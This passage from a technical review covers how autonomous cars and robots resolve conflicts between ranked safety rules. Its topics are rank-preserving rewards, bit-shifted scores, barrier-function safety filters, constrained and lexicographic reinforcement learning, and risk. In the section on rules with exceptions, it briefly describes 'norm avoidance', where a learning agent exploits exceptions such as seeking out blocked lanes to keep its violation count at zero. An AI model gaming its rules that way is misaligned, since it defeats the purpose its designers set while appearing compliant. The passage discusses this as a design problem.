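Here $\rho_i$ is the robustness of rule $i$, and the step function is 1 if the trajectory keeps the rule and 0 if the trajectory breaks it. The constant $a$ must be greater than 2, and the robustness scores must lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$.

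With three rules and $a = 2.01$, the value Veer and colleagues use, keeping the first rule earns about 8.12. Keeping the second and third earns 4.04 and 2.01, a total of 6.05, which is 2.07 less. The average robustness, the other part of the reward, can differ between two trajectories by at most 2.01, so it can't reverse the order. Veer and colleagues prove that this order holds for any number of rules.

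The method ranks trajectories correctly by which rules they break, but it uses average robustness to settle ties within a rank. When the car can't keep an important rule, the method may therefore choose a trajectory that breaks it more badly than necessary. Suppose every available trajectory breaks the collision rule and keeps the others. One with a worse collision can win by having larger safety margins on minor rules, because the average gives a centimetre of unneeded room the same weight as a centimetre of overlap (assuming the same scaling).

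The step function causes another problem. It is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient doesn't help a solver improve a plan. Veer and colleagues replace it with a smooth S-shaped curve, but their proof doesn't cover that version. Take two rules, and the curve they use to illustrate the reward:

| Plan | Robustness of rule 1 | Robustness of rule 2 | Exact rank | Smooth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
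| A | +0.01 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.08 |
| B | −0.01 | +0.5 | 3 | 3.97 |

Plan A should win because it keeps the more important rule, but plan B gets the higher reward. Near zero, the smooth curve has almost the same value whether a rule is kept or broken. A designer could guard against this by adding a safety margin to the important rules.

The smooth reward also has many local maxima, where every small change makes the plan worse even though a much better plan exists elsewhere. Veer and colleagues therefore plan in two stages. The planner first generates 7,776 rough trajectories, one for every sequence of five choices from six combinations of acceleration and steering. A graphics processor scores them all, and the planner picks the best in less than 0.04 seconds. It then improves that trajectory with ten gradient steps. In tests, the two stages together took about 0.09 seconds on average in road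 scenarios and at most 0.133 seconds at an intersection.

The planner handled several versions of the stationary-vehicle problem without retuning. When the controlled car was going too fast to stop and there was a gap to its left, it crossed the dashed line. When another car filled that gap, the controlled car crossed the solid line and passed on the shoulder. When it was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped and broke the minimum-speed rule, which ranks below the lane rules. These are the right choices for the given ranking, but there were only six scenarios, and the other vehicles' movements were known in advance.

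### Packing the ranking into bits

Halder and colleagues' single score, introduced in the previous section, also records how badly a plan breaks each rule. To build it, they write each violation level in binary and place the binary numbers side by side, with the most important rule on the left. A rule with $m$ violation levels, plus level 0, needs $\lceil \log_2(m+1) \rceil$ bits. In the broken-down vehicle example, collision needs 1 bit, progress 3 and lane keeping 2, which gives the scores from the previous section:

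| Trajectory | Levels | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0, 1, 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0, 1, 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest, and doesn't return | 0, 1, 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane | 0, 5, 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1, 4, 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The method is called bit-shifting because it shifts bits to the left, which computers can do very quickly. An engineer can also reverse the conversion to recover every rule's violation level from the score alone. If each rule has only one violation level, the score is one less than Veer and colleagues' rank.

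This score changes in jumps, so a solver can't follow its gradient. Halder and colleagues instead use a sampling method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). The solver starts with a guess at the best sequence of steering and acceleration commands, adds random changes to produce many variants, and simulates each one. It moves the guess towards the variants with the lowest scores and repeats the process with smaller changes. In the driving experiments it ran 20 rounds, with 1,000 variants in the first and 100 in the last, or about 11,000 simulated trajectories per plan. It then returned the one with the lowest score.

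A sampling solver may miss the best plan. To find out how often this matters, Halder and colleagues ran theirs on 10,000 small problems whose exact solution they could compute. An earlier version's scores averaged 4.13% above the optimum, and their improvements reduced this to 0.26%. But a small percentage gap in this score can hide large errors. Once a plan breaks an important rule, the leftmost bits make up nearly all of the score, so even a serious and avoidable violation of a minor rule barely changes it.

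The comparison with other solvers on the 1,750 traffic scenarios is more informative. Each solver tried about the same number of trajectories, and Halder and colleagues tuned the alternatives to beat their own solver as often as possible. Their solver did at least as well as simple random search in 93.1% of scenarios and at least as well as a planner called Frenetix in 74.2%, so Frenetix found a strictly better plan in about a quarter of them. The scoring method guarantees that a better plan has a lower score, but the car may still not drive the least bad plan available.

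The planner is also not fast enough yet. It plans in steps of 0.2 seconds, but computing a plan takes an average of 0.38 seconds on a powerful workstation processor. Unless the planner runs on faster hardware or tries fewer trajectories, each plan will be out of date before it is ready.

### Safety filters around a learned controller

A learned controller already proposes an action, so a designer may not want a second planner to replace it. A safety filter changes the proposed action as little as possible to keep the safety rules. (Designers can also build such a filter into the network and train the two together.)

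Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state that is zero or more when the state is safe. Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, give the standard condition:

$$\dot h(x, u) + \gamma h(x) \ge 0.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The closer the machine gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it must approach that edge. For example, let $h$ be the distance in metres between a robot arm and a person's hand, and let $\gamma$ be 2 per second. The arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is half a metre away, but only 0.2 metres per second at 10 centimetres. If the condition holds at every moment, the arm never reaches the hand.

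For many machines this condition is linear in the action, so the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x, u) + \gamma h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the action that the controller proposed. The filter doesn't need to know how the controller chose that action, so it can work with a neural network as well as with a hand-written formula.

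With several barrier functions, the program may have no solution. Maithani, Arab and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, consider a robot arm working next to a person whose head and hand both come close to it. They rank the head above the hand. Their filter always enforces the head constraint but may loosen the hand constraint by a slack $\delta$:

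$$\min_{u,\ \delta \ge 0}\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \beta\delta^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_{\text{head}} \ge -\gamma h_{\text{head}}, \qquad \dot h_{\text{hand}} \ge -\gamma h_{\text{hand}} - \delta.$$

Maithani and colleagues tested the filter on a real seven-joint arm with a depth camera that tracked the person 60 times a second. The solver needed 0.16 milliseconds of each 16.6-millisecond cycle. The arm consistently moved away from the head. It also avoided a hand that approached quickly, but a slow-moving hand could touch the arm. They consider this acceptable, since people who work with a robot sometimes want to touch it.

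The penalty on $\delta$ is squared, so it isn't exact. The filter will loosen the hand constraint even when it could keep both constraints, if this lets the arm follow its proposed motion more closely. Maithani and colleagues prove that this effect vanishes as $\beta$ grows without limit, but the values they use are far too small to make it negligible. One of their simulations has three obstacles, with a weight of 200 on following the proposed motion and 250 on the slack for the least important obstacle. If no other obstacle were nearby and the arm could move only straight towards or away from that one, these weights would let it keep about 44% of any speed above the constraint's limit.

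The slack became positive in all 40 runs with a person, peaking at between about 0.2 and 1.0 metres per second. These figures don't measure how often the head and hand constraints conflicted, because the filter would have used some slack even without a conflict.

The simulation does provide evidence for the ranking. Maithani and colleagues ran ten trials at each of three difficulty levels, with obstacles that chased the arm. Without slack in the filter, the arm sometimes hit even the most important obstacle. With slack on the other two, it always avoided that one, and any violations involved only the other two. However, the arm performed its task less well with slack. In the hardest trials, the average tracking error was about 0.70 with slack and 0.40 without it.

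### Strict priorities inside a filter

Penalty weights on several slacks bring back the usual problems with weighting. In 2023, Lee, Kim and Ames proposed a hierarchical relaxation, in which a filter loosens safety constraints according to their priority. They applied it to a four-legged robot moving through a cluttered space. Luo and colleagues instead use the sequential method at every control step. Their filter solves one quadratic program per priority level and fixes each result, so the next level can choose only among actions that preserve it.

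In their experiments, a person guides a robot arm by a handle, as a patient might in rehabilitation. The filter must always respect the joint limits and avoid collisions. Below those strict rules come three priorities:

1. Keep the force at the handle as the ordinary controller intended.
2. Limit the kinetic energy of the whole arm, with slack if necessary.
3. Keep the remaining joint motion, which doesn't affect the handle, as close as possible to what the controller proposed.

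Luo and colleagues suddenly moved the arm's target position by 20 centimetres, which made the arm accelerate. A single-level filter kept the energy below its limit but considerably changed the force at the handle. The hierarchical filter kept that force exactly as intended and let the energy exceed its limit, but changed the spare joint motion to keep the excess as small as it could.

This ranking places a performance goal above a safety limit. Luo and colleagues justify this by arguing that nobody knows exactly how much energy is safe, since this depends on the person and the situation, and that a brief excess may be tolerable. In another experiment, they applied a force that varied regularly and put the energy limit first, which only required swapping two levels. The arm then never exceeded the limit just to preserve the feel of the handle.

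Both this study and the one by Maithani and colleagues filtered the output of conventional controllers, not learned ones. Conventional controllers' commands are usually smooth. A neural network may propose more erratic actions, which would make the filter intervene more often. Luo and colleagues' method also requires that the strict rules never conflict. If a conflict is possible, the only remedy they suggest is to warn the person, for example through a virtual-reality headset.

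### Dropping rules instead of loosening them

A filter that loosens constraints may break many rules slightly when it could have broken only one. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping some of the soft constraints entirely and enforcing as many of the rest as possible.

Suppose three rules restrict a robot's speed. One requires at least 2 metres per second, another at most 1, and the third at most 1.2. If the filter minimises the sum of the squared violations, the robot moves at 1.4 metres per second and breaks all three rules. If the filter drops the first rule instead, the robot can keep the other two.

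Finding the largest set of compatible constraints is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Rousseas and colleagues use a faster search that doesn't always find the largest set. They look for the biggest ball that fits inside the set of permitted actions, which requires only a linear program. The constraints are compatible if the ball's radius $r$ is zero or more. If $r$ is negative, they conflict, and $-r$ is the smallest amount by which the filter would have to loosen all of them together (after adjusting for their scales).

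In the speed example, $r$ is −0.5. Loosening every rule by half a metre per second would permit a speed of exactly 1.5.

Solving the linear program also identifies a small group of constraints that can't all hold, so the filter must drop at least one of them. If an action has $m$ numbers, the group has at most $m + 1$ members. A robot that moves in a plane has two velocity components, so the filter never has to consider more than three constraints at a time, even if there are hundreds.

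In the example, the group contains the first two rules. Dropping the second would leave a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 1.2, which still conflict. Dropping the first resolves every conflict, so the method drops that one. If other conflicts remained, it would repeat the process. At the end, it restores any dropped constraints that no longer conflict with the rest.

The method chooses what to drop mainly by how much each removal helps make the rest compatible. It never drops hard constraints, but it doesn't rank the soft ones by importance. If the first rule in the example kept the robot out of a forklift's path, dropping it would be a mistake, even though doing so lets the robot keep two other rules.

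Dropping a rule also removes any limit on how far the controller can break it. If a car drops its speed limit to get out of an ambulance's way, nothing keeps it from exceeding the limit by more than 5 km/h, even if that would be enough. Dropping makes more sense when even a small violation defeats the rule's purpose. For instance, a robot that must stay out of a camera's view gains little by being only slightly visible.

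### Safe now and trapped later

A filter checks only the next action, and this can lead it into a worse violation than the one it avoids. Consider a car that approaches a broken-down vehicle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Collision avoidance ranks above lane keeping. Suppose the filter uses the gap to the vehicle as its barrier function, with $\gamma$ equal to 2 per second, and assumes that the car can change its speed instantly. (Maithani and colleagues make this assumption for the joints of their robot arm, where it is more realistic.)

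The filter permits a speed of up to twice the gap, so it doesn't intervene until the car is 10 metres away. At 26 metres, the car keeps both rules, and the filter passes on the learned controller's command to continue straight ahead. The car could still brake to a stop, which takes 25 metres, or pull out. Pulling out takes 1 second and 20 metres if the car needs to move 2 metres sideways and can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared. By 19 metres, the car can no longer do either, although it still hasn't broken any rule.

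At 10 metres, the filter finally requires a deceleration of 40 metres per second squared, five times what the brakes can provide. Even with maximum braking from that point, the car hits the vehicle at about 15.5 metres per second, or 56 km/h. The ranking was supposed to prevent the car from staying in its lane and crashing, but this happens even though the filter never puts lane keeping above collision avoidance.

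The repair from the first section would make the filter start braking at 25 metres, because it counts a state as safe only if there is room to brake. This works for a single obstacle and a known braking force. With several rules, each barrier function may be sound on its own, but the combination can still lead to a state where breaking a rule is unavoidable. For example, braking for the vehicle ahead might cause a collision with a lorry behind. Maithani and colleagues prove that a robot surrounded by several danger zones can be in a safe state and still eventually enter at least one of them, whatever it does. Rousseas and colleagues describe guaranteeing that a controller's constraints will remain compatible as a challenge for both barrier functions and MPC.

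Planning further ahead helps because the planner can detect a crash while there is still time to leave the lane. But a planner has the same weakness when the obstacle is beyond the end of its plan. No plan then includes a collision, so all plans tie on the most important rule and the choice depends on lane keeping. Arnström and Garofalo's controller plans only 0.3 seconds ahead, or 6 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Halder and colleagues' planner plans 3 seconds ahead, or 60 metres at the same speed, which is enough distance to stop.

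Halder and colleagues report that their solve time grows in proportion to how far ahead the controller plans. Doubling the plan to 6 seconds would therefore raise the average solve time to about 0.76 seconds, during which the car would travel another 15 metres.

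## How can priorities be trained into a policy?

A planner that searches for the least bad action while the car is moving may take too long. Training a policy does most of this computation beforehand, so on the road the policy only has to compute an output from its latest observations. However, training usually optimises an average over many situations, and the conflicts that priorities are meant to resolve may be rare.

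Reinforcement learning usually treats the task as a Markov decision process. In each state the policy picks an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c_i$ for each safety rule and a limit $d_i$ on its expected total:

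$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J(\pi)$ is its expected reward, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. For example, if each collision has a cost of 1, $d_i$ is roughly the number of collisions per drive that the designer will accept.

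### When no policy can meet the limits

A common training method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines, turns each constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda_i$, its Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy on the penalised reward and updating the weights:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i)\big),$$

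where $\eta$ is a step size. A multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the multiplier grows early in training, when the policy can't yet meet the constraint, and ideally settles at the right trade-off. This saves the designer from tuning the weights by hand. The policy still optimises a weighted sum, though, with the same weights in every scene.

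If no policy can meet all the limits, at least one multiplier keeps growing. Suppose a robot earns reward for time spent in a main area, but must also spend at least 60% of its time in each of two other areas. The two shortfalls always add up to at least 20 percentage points, so the penalties eventually outweigh the reward and the robot stops visiting the main area. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) reports that in a similar simulated task with infeasible requirements, the policy trained with fixed limits did not monitor the main area at all.

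The multipliers also determine how the robot splits its time between the other two areas. The robot goes to whichever area has the larger multiplier, which makes the other multiplier rise, so over a long training run each area gets about 50%. If an engineer rewrites the second requirement as 36 minutes per hour and leaves the step size unchanged, the second multiplier grows 60 times as fast for the same shortfall, and each unit of it has 60 times the effect. The second area then ends up with almost its full 60% and the first with about 40%, although nobody decided that the second area mattered more.

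Even these shares are averages over training, and at any one moment the policy may spend all its time in one area. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro note in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) that, even when the constraints can be met, such algorithms can't guarantee a final result that meets them unless they choose at random among all the solutions produced during training.

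### Infeasible states and infeasible policies

A growing multiplier may mean that the constraints conflict, or just that the policy needs more training. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases for individual states. They call a state infeasible if no policy can meet the constraints from there, and a policy infeasible in a state if it fails to meet them from there, even though another policy might succeed.

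The car in the first section needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so its state is feasible 30 metres from a wall. A policy that brakes at only 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres, so it is infeasible there, but more training may fix it. At 15 metres, the state itself is infeasible. Training can then affect only how the car crashes or, if it can leave its lane, what it does instead.

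Yang, Zheng and colleagues show this with a simulated emergency-braking task. After 50 training steps, the policy let the car enter a region from which it was bound to break the safety constraint later, but after 10,000 steps it kept the car out. An engineer who had loosened the constraint after 50 steps would have given up safety unnecessarily.

### Loosening the limits during training

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training choose how far to loosen each constraint. The designer sets a price $h(u)$ for loosening the constraints by amounts $u = (u_1, \dots, u_m)$. If $V(u)$ is the best reward any policy can earn under the loosened constraints, training looks for the point where

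$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial u_i}(u^*) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial u_i}(u^*) \quad\text{for every } i.$$

At that point, loosening a constraint slightly further would cost as much as it gains. (Hounie and colleagues minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, so their formula has a minus sign, and they use a more general condition where the derivative doesn't exist.)

Computing $V(u)$ for every possible $u$ would be impractical, but Hounie and colleagues prove that maximising the reward minus $h(u)$, over the policy and $u$ together, gives the same answer. The marginal gain from loosening a constraint is its Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm already tracks. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows that if the penalty $h(u)$ is $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i u_i^2$, the marginal gain equals the marginal penalty when $u_i = \lambda_i/\beta$. A growing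 multiplier therefore loosens its constraint until some policy can meet it, and then the multiplier stops growing.

Suppose a robot must spend 40% of its time watching each of two areas. Every hour of watching the second area also requires an hour of travel, so the two requirements together take 120% of the robot's time. The reward is the share of time left for the main area:

$$V(u) = 1 - (0.4 - u_1) - 2(0.4 - u_2) = u_1 + 2u_2 - 0.2.$$

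With a penalty of $5(u_1^2 + u_2^2)$, the balance requires $10u_1 = 1$ and $10u_2 = 2$, so $u_1 = 0.1$ and $u_2 = 0.2$. The robot spends 30% of its time watching the first area, 20% watching the second, and 20% traveling, which leaves 30% for the main area.

Training has cut the first requirement by a quarter and the second by half, because the second is harder to meet. Hounie and colleagues intend this, and it makes sense when a designer doesn't know what level to demand. For safety rules it is a risky default, since the hardest rule to keep may also be the most important. If the second area is where fires start, the designer could change the penalty on loosening to $2.5u_1^2 + 20u_2^2$. Training then loosens the first requirement by 0.2 and the second by 0.05, so the robot watches the first area for 20% of its time and the second for 35%.

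These penalties for loosening constraints are much like weights. Hounie and colleagues show that when the penalty for loosening is linear, their method is equivalent to ordinary fixed penalties, provided the policy doesn't keep any constraint with room to spare. Like the squared penalties in the previous section, a squared penalty for loosening may lead training to loosen constraints that it could have kept.

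Ding and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning. In a randomly generated problem with 20 states and five actions, the method loosened the constraints less when the penalty for loosening them was raised. In the monitoring task, the new policy divided the robot's time among all three areas and earned more reward than the policy trained with fixed limits. These are small problems, and Ding and colleagues leave function approximation, including neural networks, to future work. Training a neural network may also stall at a poor policy. The multipliers would then be large because the policy is bad, and the method would loosen constraints that a better policy could keep.

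### One value function per rule

Lexicographic reinforcement learning ranks the objectives instead of weighting them. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns a separate Q-function for each objective. $Q_i(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward on objective $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a safety rule, the reward can be minus the violation cost.

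To choose an action, the agent starts with the set of all actions, $\Delta_0$, and filters it once per objective:

$$\Delta_i = \Big\{a \in \Delta_{i-1} :\ Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}} Q_i(s,a') - \tau\Big\}.$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is necessary because learned values almost never tie exactly.

Here are some invented values for a car behind a broken-down vehicle:

| Action | Collision | Progress | Lane keeping |
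|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.010 | −8.00 | 0 |
| Pull out | −0.012 | −1.00 | −2 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | −0.050 | −1.02 | 0 |

With the same ranking, the car's choice changes with the tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the car waits because waiting has 0.002 fewer predicted collisions than pulling out, a difference that may be only estimation error. With a tolerance of 0.005, waiting and pulling out tie on collision, and the car pulls out because that makes more progress. With a tolerance of 0.05, all three actions pass the collision filter. Pulling out and squeezing past then tie on progress, and the car squeezes past because that keeps to its lane better, even though it has five times the predicted collisions of waiting.

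Small losses can also accumulate over a drive, since the agent may use up the tolerance at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once training has converged, the expected loss on each of the two most important objectives is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, this bound is 100 times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.005 could in the worst case increase the expected number of collisions by half a collision.

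They also prove that the agent learns an exactly optimal policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. They call this condition quite strong, because designers generally can't know that difference in advance. (Taken literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, in which case the lower objectives would never matter, so it presumably refers only to actions whose values differ.)

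Because the filter compares every action with the best remaining one, it always returns an action, even when pairwise comparisons with a tolerance would form a cycle. But removing an action that the agent wouldn't have chosen can change its choice. For example, the three plans from the section on strict rankings have costs of (3.000, 3), (3.001, 2) and (3.002, 1). With a tolerance of 0.0015, the filter keeps the first two plans and picks the second. Without the first plan, it keeps the other two and picks the third.

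Skalse and colleagues also describe a version that trains the policy directly. Like the sequential method in the previous section, it takes the objectives in order of priority, but it lets the earlier ones get worse by up to the tolerance. This version uses Lagrange multipliers too, but each limit is a value the policy has already attained, so the designer doesn't have to guess how much safety is possible. Neither version guarantees safety during training.

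### How thresholds can fail

Lexicographic reinforcement learning goes back at least to a 1998 algorithm by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, which Skalse and colleagues identify as a special case of their own algorithm with the tolerance set to zero. A related method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, treats an objective as satisfied once its value reaches a set level. In 2024 Tercan and Prabhu described shortcomings of that method and proposed a replacement that improves the most important unsatisfied objective in a direction that doesn't harm the more important ones.

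A risk threshold can lead an agent to exceed a limit it could have met. Suppose a car must keep its total collision risk for a drive below 0.10, and the drive has two junctions. At the first, waiting has a risk of 0.05 and hurrying has a risk of 0.08. At the second, waiting has no risk and hurrying has a risk of 0.08. At the second junction, the agent considers only the risk still ahead, so it hurries because 0.08 is under the threshold. At the first junction, it therefore expects a total risk of 0.13 if it waits and 0.16 if it hurries. Both exceed the threshold, so it chooses the lower risk and waits. The total risk is then 0.13, but the car could have kept it to 0.08 by hurrying at the first junction and waiting at the second.

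### When is a strict ranking rational?

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, start from the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, which von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It has four axioms about preferences between gambles:

- **Completeness**: any two gambles can be compared.
- **Transitivity**: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
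- **Independence**: mixing the same third gamble into two others, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity**: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) can assign each outcome a single number and maximise its expected value. Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, a list of numbers replaces the single number. The lists are compared lexicographically, so a later number matters only when all the earlier ones tie.

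For a car, continuity implies that some chance of a fatal crash is small enough to be worth taking to arrive on time rather than late. Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for safe outcomes, but otherwise replace it with an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. The agent must then maximise the probability of staying safe and consider everything else only to break ties.

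A car that followed this axiom would accept any delay to reduce its crash risk by one in a trillion, which few human drivers would do. It would probably never drive anywhere. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. The axioms also don't justify the tolerance that learned values need. They support only an exact ranking, because a tolerance can produce cycles, which violate transitivity.

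Still, their analysis gives a good argument for preferring rankings to CMDPs, which violate independence as well as continuity. Under a limit on average collisions, whether a car may hurry at one junction can depend on how dangerous some unrelated road is, because collisions in both places count towards the same limit. The best CMDP policy may also have to choose actions at random, and it may depend on where drives tend to start. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states and actions, and suitable discounting, always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

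### LexiSafe

Trial and error is dangerous on real machines, so some methods learn only from recorded data. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this while ranking safety above reward. Its single-cost version trains one policy network in two phases. The first trains it to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to lower costs. The second gives more weight to actions that earned more reward, and includes a penalty on cost to preserve what the network learned about safety. Both phases keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, because cost estimates are unreliable for actions that the data don't contain. The multi-cost version has one phase for each safety cost, in order of priority, followed by the reward phase.

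Yang, Liu and colleagues tested the single-cost version on 12 simulated robot tasks, with 250 runs per task. They scaled the costs so that 1 is the limit. Three methods kept the average cost below the limit in all 12 tasks:

| Method | Reward, 5 speed-limit tasks | Cost | Reward, 7 running and circling tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
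| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The other three methods each exceeded the limit in three to eight tasks. LexiSafe earned the most reward, but its costs were two to four times those of LSPC-O. FISOR would be best if lower cost always came first, as in an exact ranking. LexiSafe treats all costs below the limit as equally good, so it is closer to a ranking with acceptable thresholds.

The multi-cost version of LexiSafe learned to drive in a simulator, with one cost for crashes and one for speeding. For comparison, Yang, Liu and colleagues trained policies on a weighted sum of the two costs, with a weight of 1 on speeding and weights from 10 to 5,000 on crashes, but none of these policies was satisfactory. LexiSafe met the limits on both costs, whether crashes or speeding had higher priority.

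This is good evidence that training in phases can be easier than tuning weights. But LexiSafe met both limits under either order, so the limits were compatible, and the experiment doesn't show which one the policy would give up in a conflict. The formula for the reward phase subtracts both costs, each with its own multiplier, without ranking them. If the limits did conflict, the growth of the multipliers could again determine the compromise.

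### Rules with exceptions

A cost function may be unable to capture when a rule applies. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) adds a symbolic component that weighs arguments for and against applying a rule, such as a ban on speeding or on stopping in the road, in the current situation. The component signals violations to the learning agent, which ranks obeying the rules above its task. Alcaraz used several versions of a simulated taxi task to train agents with a strict ranking and agents whose ranking allowed some tolerance, and tracked their rewards and violations during training.

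The thesis also identifies norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to exploit exceptions to the rules. For example, if a car may cross the line whenever its lane is blocked, it could learn to seek out blocked lanes. The violation count stays at zero, so giving top priority to minimizing violations doesn't discourage this.

### Training a safety filter inside the network

A filter added after training may conflict with what the policy has learned. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the filter the last layer of the network and trains the two together. This layer, BarrierNet, solves a small quadratic program with barrier-function constraints. It is differentiable, so training can adjust the layers before it.

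The network also learns how cautious the filter should be. In the previous section, a filter with a coefficient of 2 per second intervened too late for the car's brakes. With a coefficient of 0.4, it would intervene at 50 metres and never require more than the 8 metres per second squared the brakes can provide, but it would slow the car long before necessary. Liu and colleagues let the coefficients vary during the run, so the filter can be gentle in one situation and strict in another.

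One network sets the initial coefficients from the starting state, another proposes the action, and a third adjusts the constraints during the run. Training maximises a score that combines the robustness of the STL rule with how easily the filter can satisfy its constraints within the machine's limits. Liu and colleagues report that their earlier version ignored feasibility, so the filter often had no solution and training ended early.

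This method prevents conflicts caused by badly chosen coefficients. It doesn't rank the rules, so it can't determine which to break when they really conflict. It also handles only a part of STL that excludes "or", so it can't express conditional rules such as "if an ambulance is close, move aside".

### What training ensures in a rare conflict

A CMDP limits an average, so a policy can meet that limit while always doing the wrong thing in a rare situation. Suppose the designer accepts one collision in 10,000 drives, and a certain conflict occurs once in 100,000 drives. A policy that crashes every time it meets this conflict, and never otherwise, causes a tenth of the allowed collisions. The multiplier falls to zero, so the constraint provides no training signal to improve the policy's behaviour in the conflict. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, since 250 test drives have about a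 0.25% chance of including the conflict.

Lexicographic reinforcement learning is better in principle because it applies the ranking in every state. But Skalse and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In a million training drives, the agent would meet this conflict about ten times. A neural network would have to estimate its action values there mostly from more common situations, and errors larger than the tolerance could eliminate the right action.

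Recorded data have the same weakness. The theory behind LexiSafe uses a coverage number, which is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the learned policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded policy took it there. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to this number. If the recorded drivers swerved in one step out of 100,000 and the learned policy would swerve in one out of 1,000, the number is at least 100. If the drivers never swerved, the theory gives no guarantee for a policy that does. Careful drivers avoid conflicts, so their recordings may contain very few.

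One approach is to put a separate constraint on every training example. Some constraints may be too hard to satisfy, so training needs to loosen them. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses a linear penalty on loosening, which caps each constraint's multiplier (its weight in training) and tends to loosen only a few constraints. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, finds that a squared penalty loosens constraints most where enforcing them would hurt the training objective most. In driving, those would probably be the examples where safety rules conflict. An engineer could look up which constraints were loosened, but this doesn't help with conflicts that are missing from the data.

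A safety filter enforces its constraints even in situations that never came up in training, as long as its model of the machine is accurate and its optimisation problem has a solution. BarrierNet enforces its constraints this way at every step, though training can improve their feasibility only on the runs it simulates. To handle cases where the rules can't all hold, a designer could put a filter with ranked constraints after the learned policy. The ranking would then apply even to conflicts that were absent from training, although the filter would still look only one step ahead.

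## How should uncertainty change the choice?

The outcome of a car's plan depends partly on what other people do, so the car is choosing between gambles. Suppose a designer ranks safely overtaking a broken-down vehicle above waiting behind it, and waiting above a collision. That ranking doesn't determine whether the car should overtake when doing so has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision.

Ranking plans by their expected violations would let the collision rule settle almost every choice, because nearly every action carries some collision risk and even a tiny difference in that risk would decide the ranking. The same happens under the Safety First axiom that Shakerinava and colleagues study.

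Absolute moral rules have the same problem. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that a strict priority may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical, depending on how it treats risk. A rule that covers only harm that is certain almost never applies, and a rule that covers any risk of harm forbids nearly everything. A threshold of acceptable risk avoids both problems, but the rule may then permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance.

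### Four measures of risk

Let $f$ be the violation of a rule under some plan, which is now a random quantity. Four common measures turn it into a single number:

- **Expected value**: the average of $f$, weighted by probability.
- **Worst case**: the largest violation that can occur.
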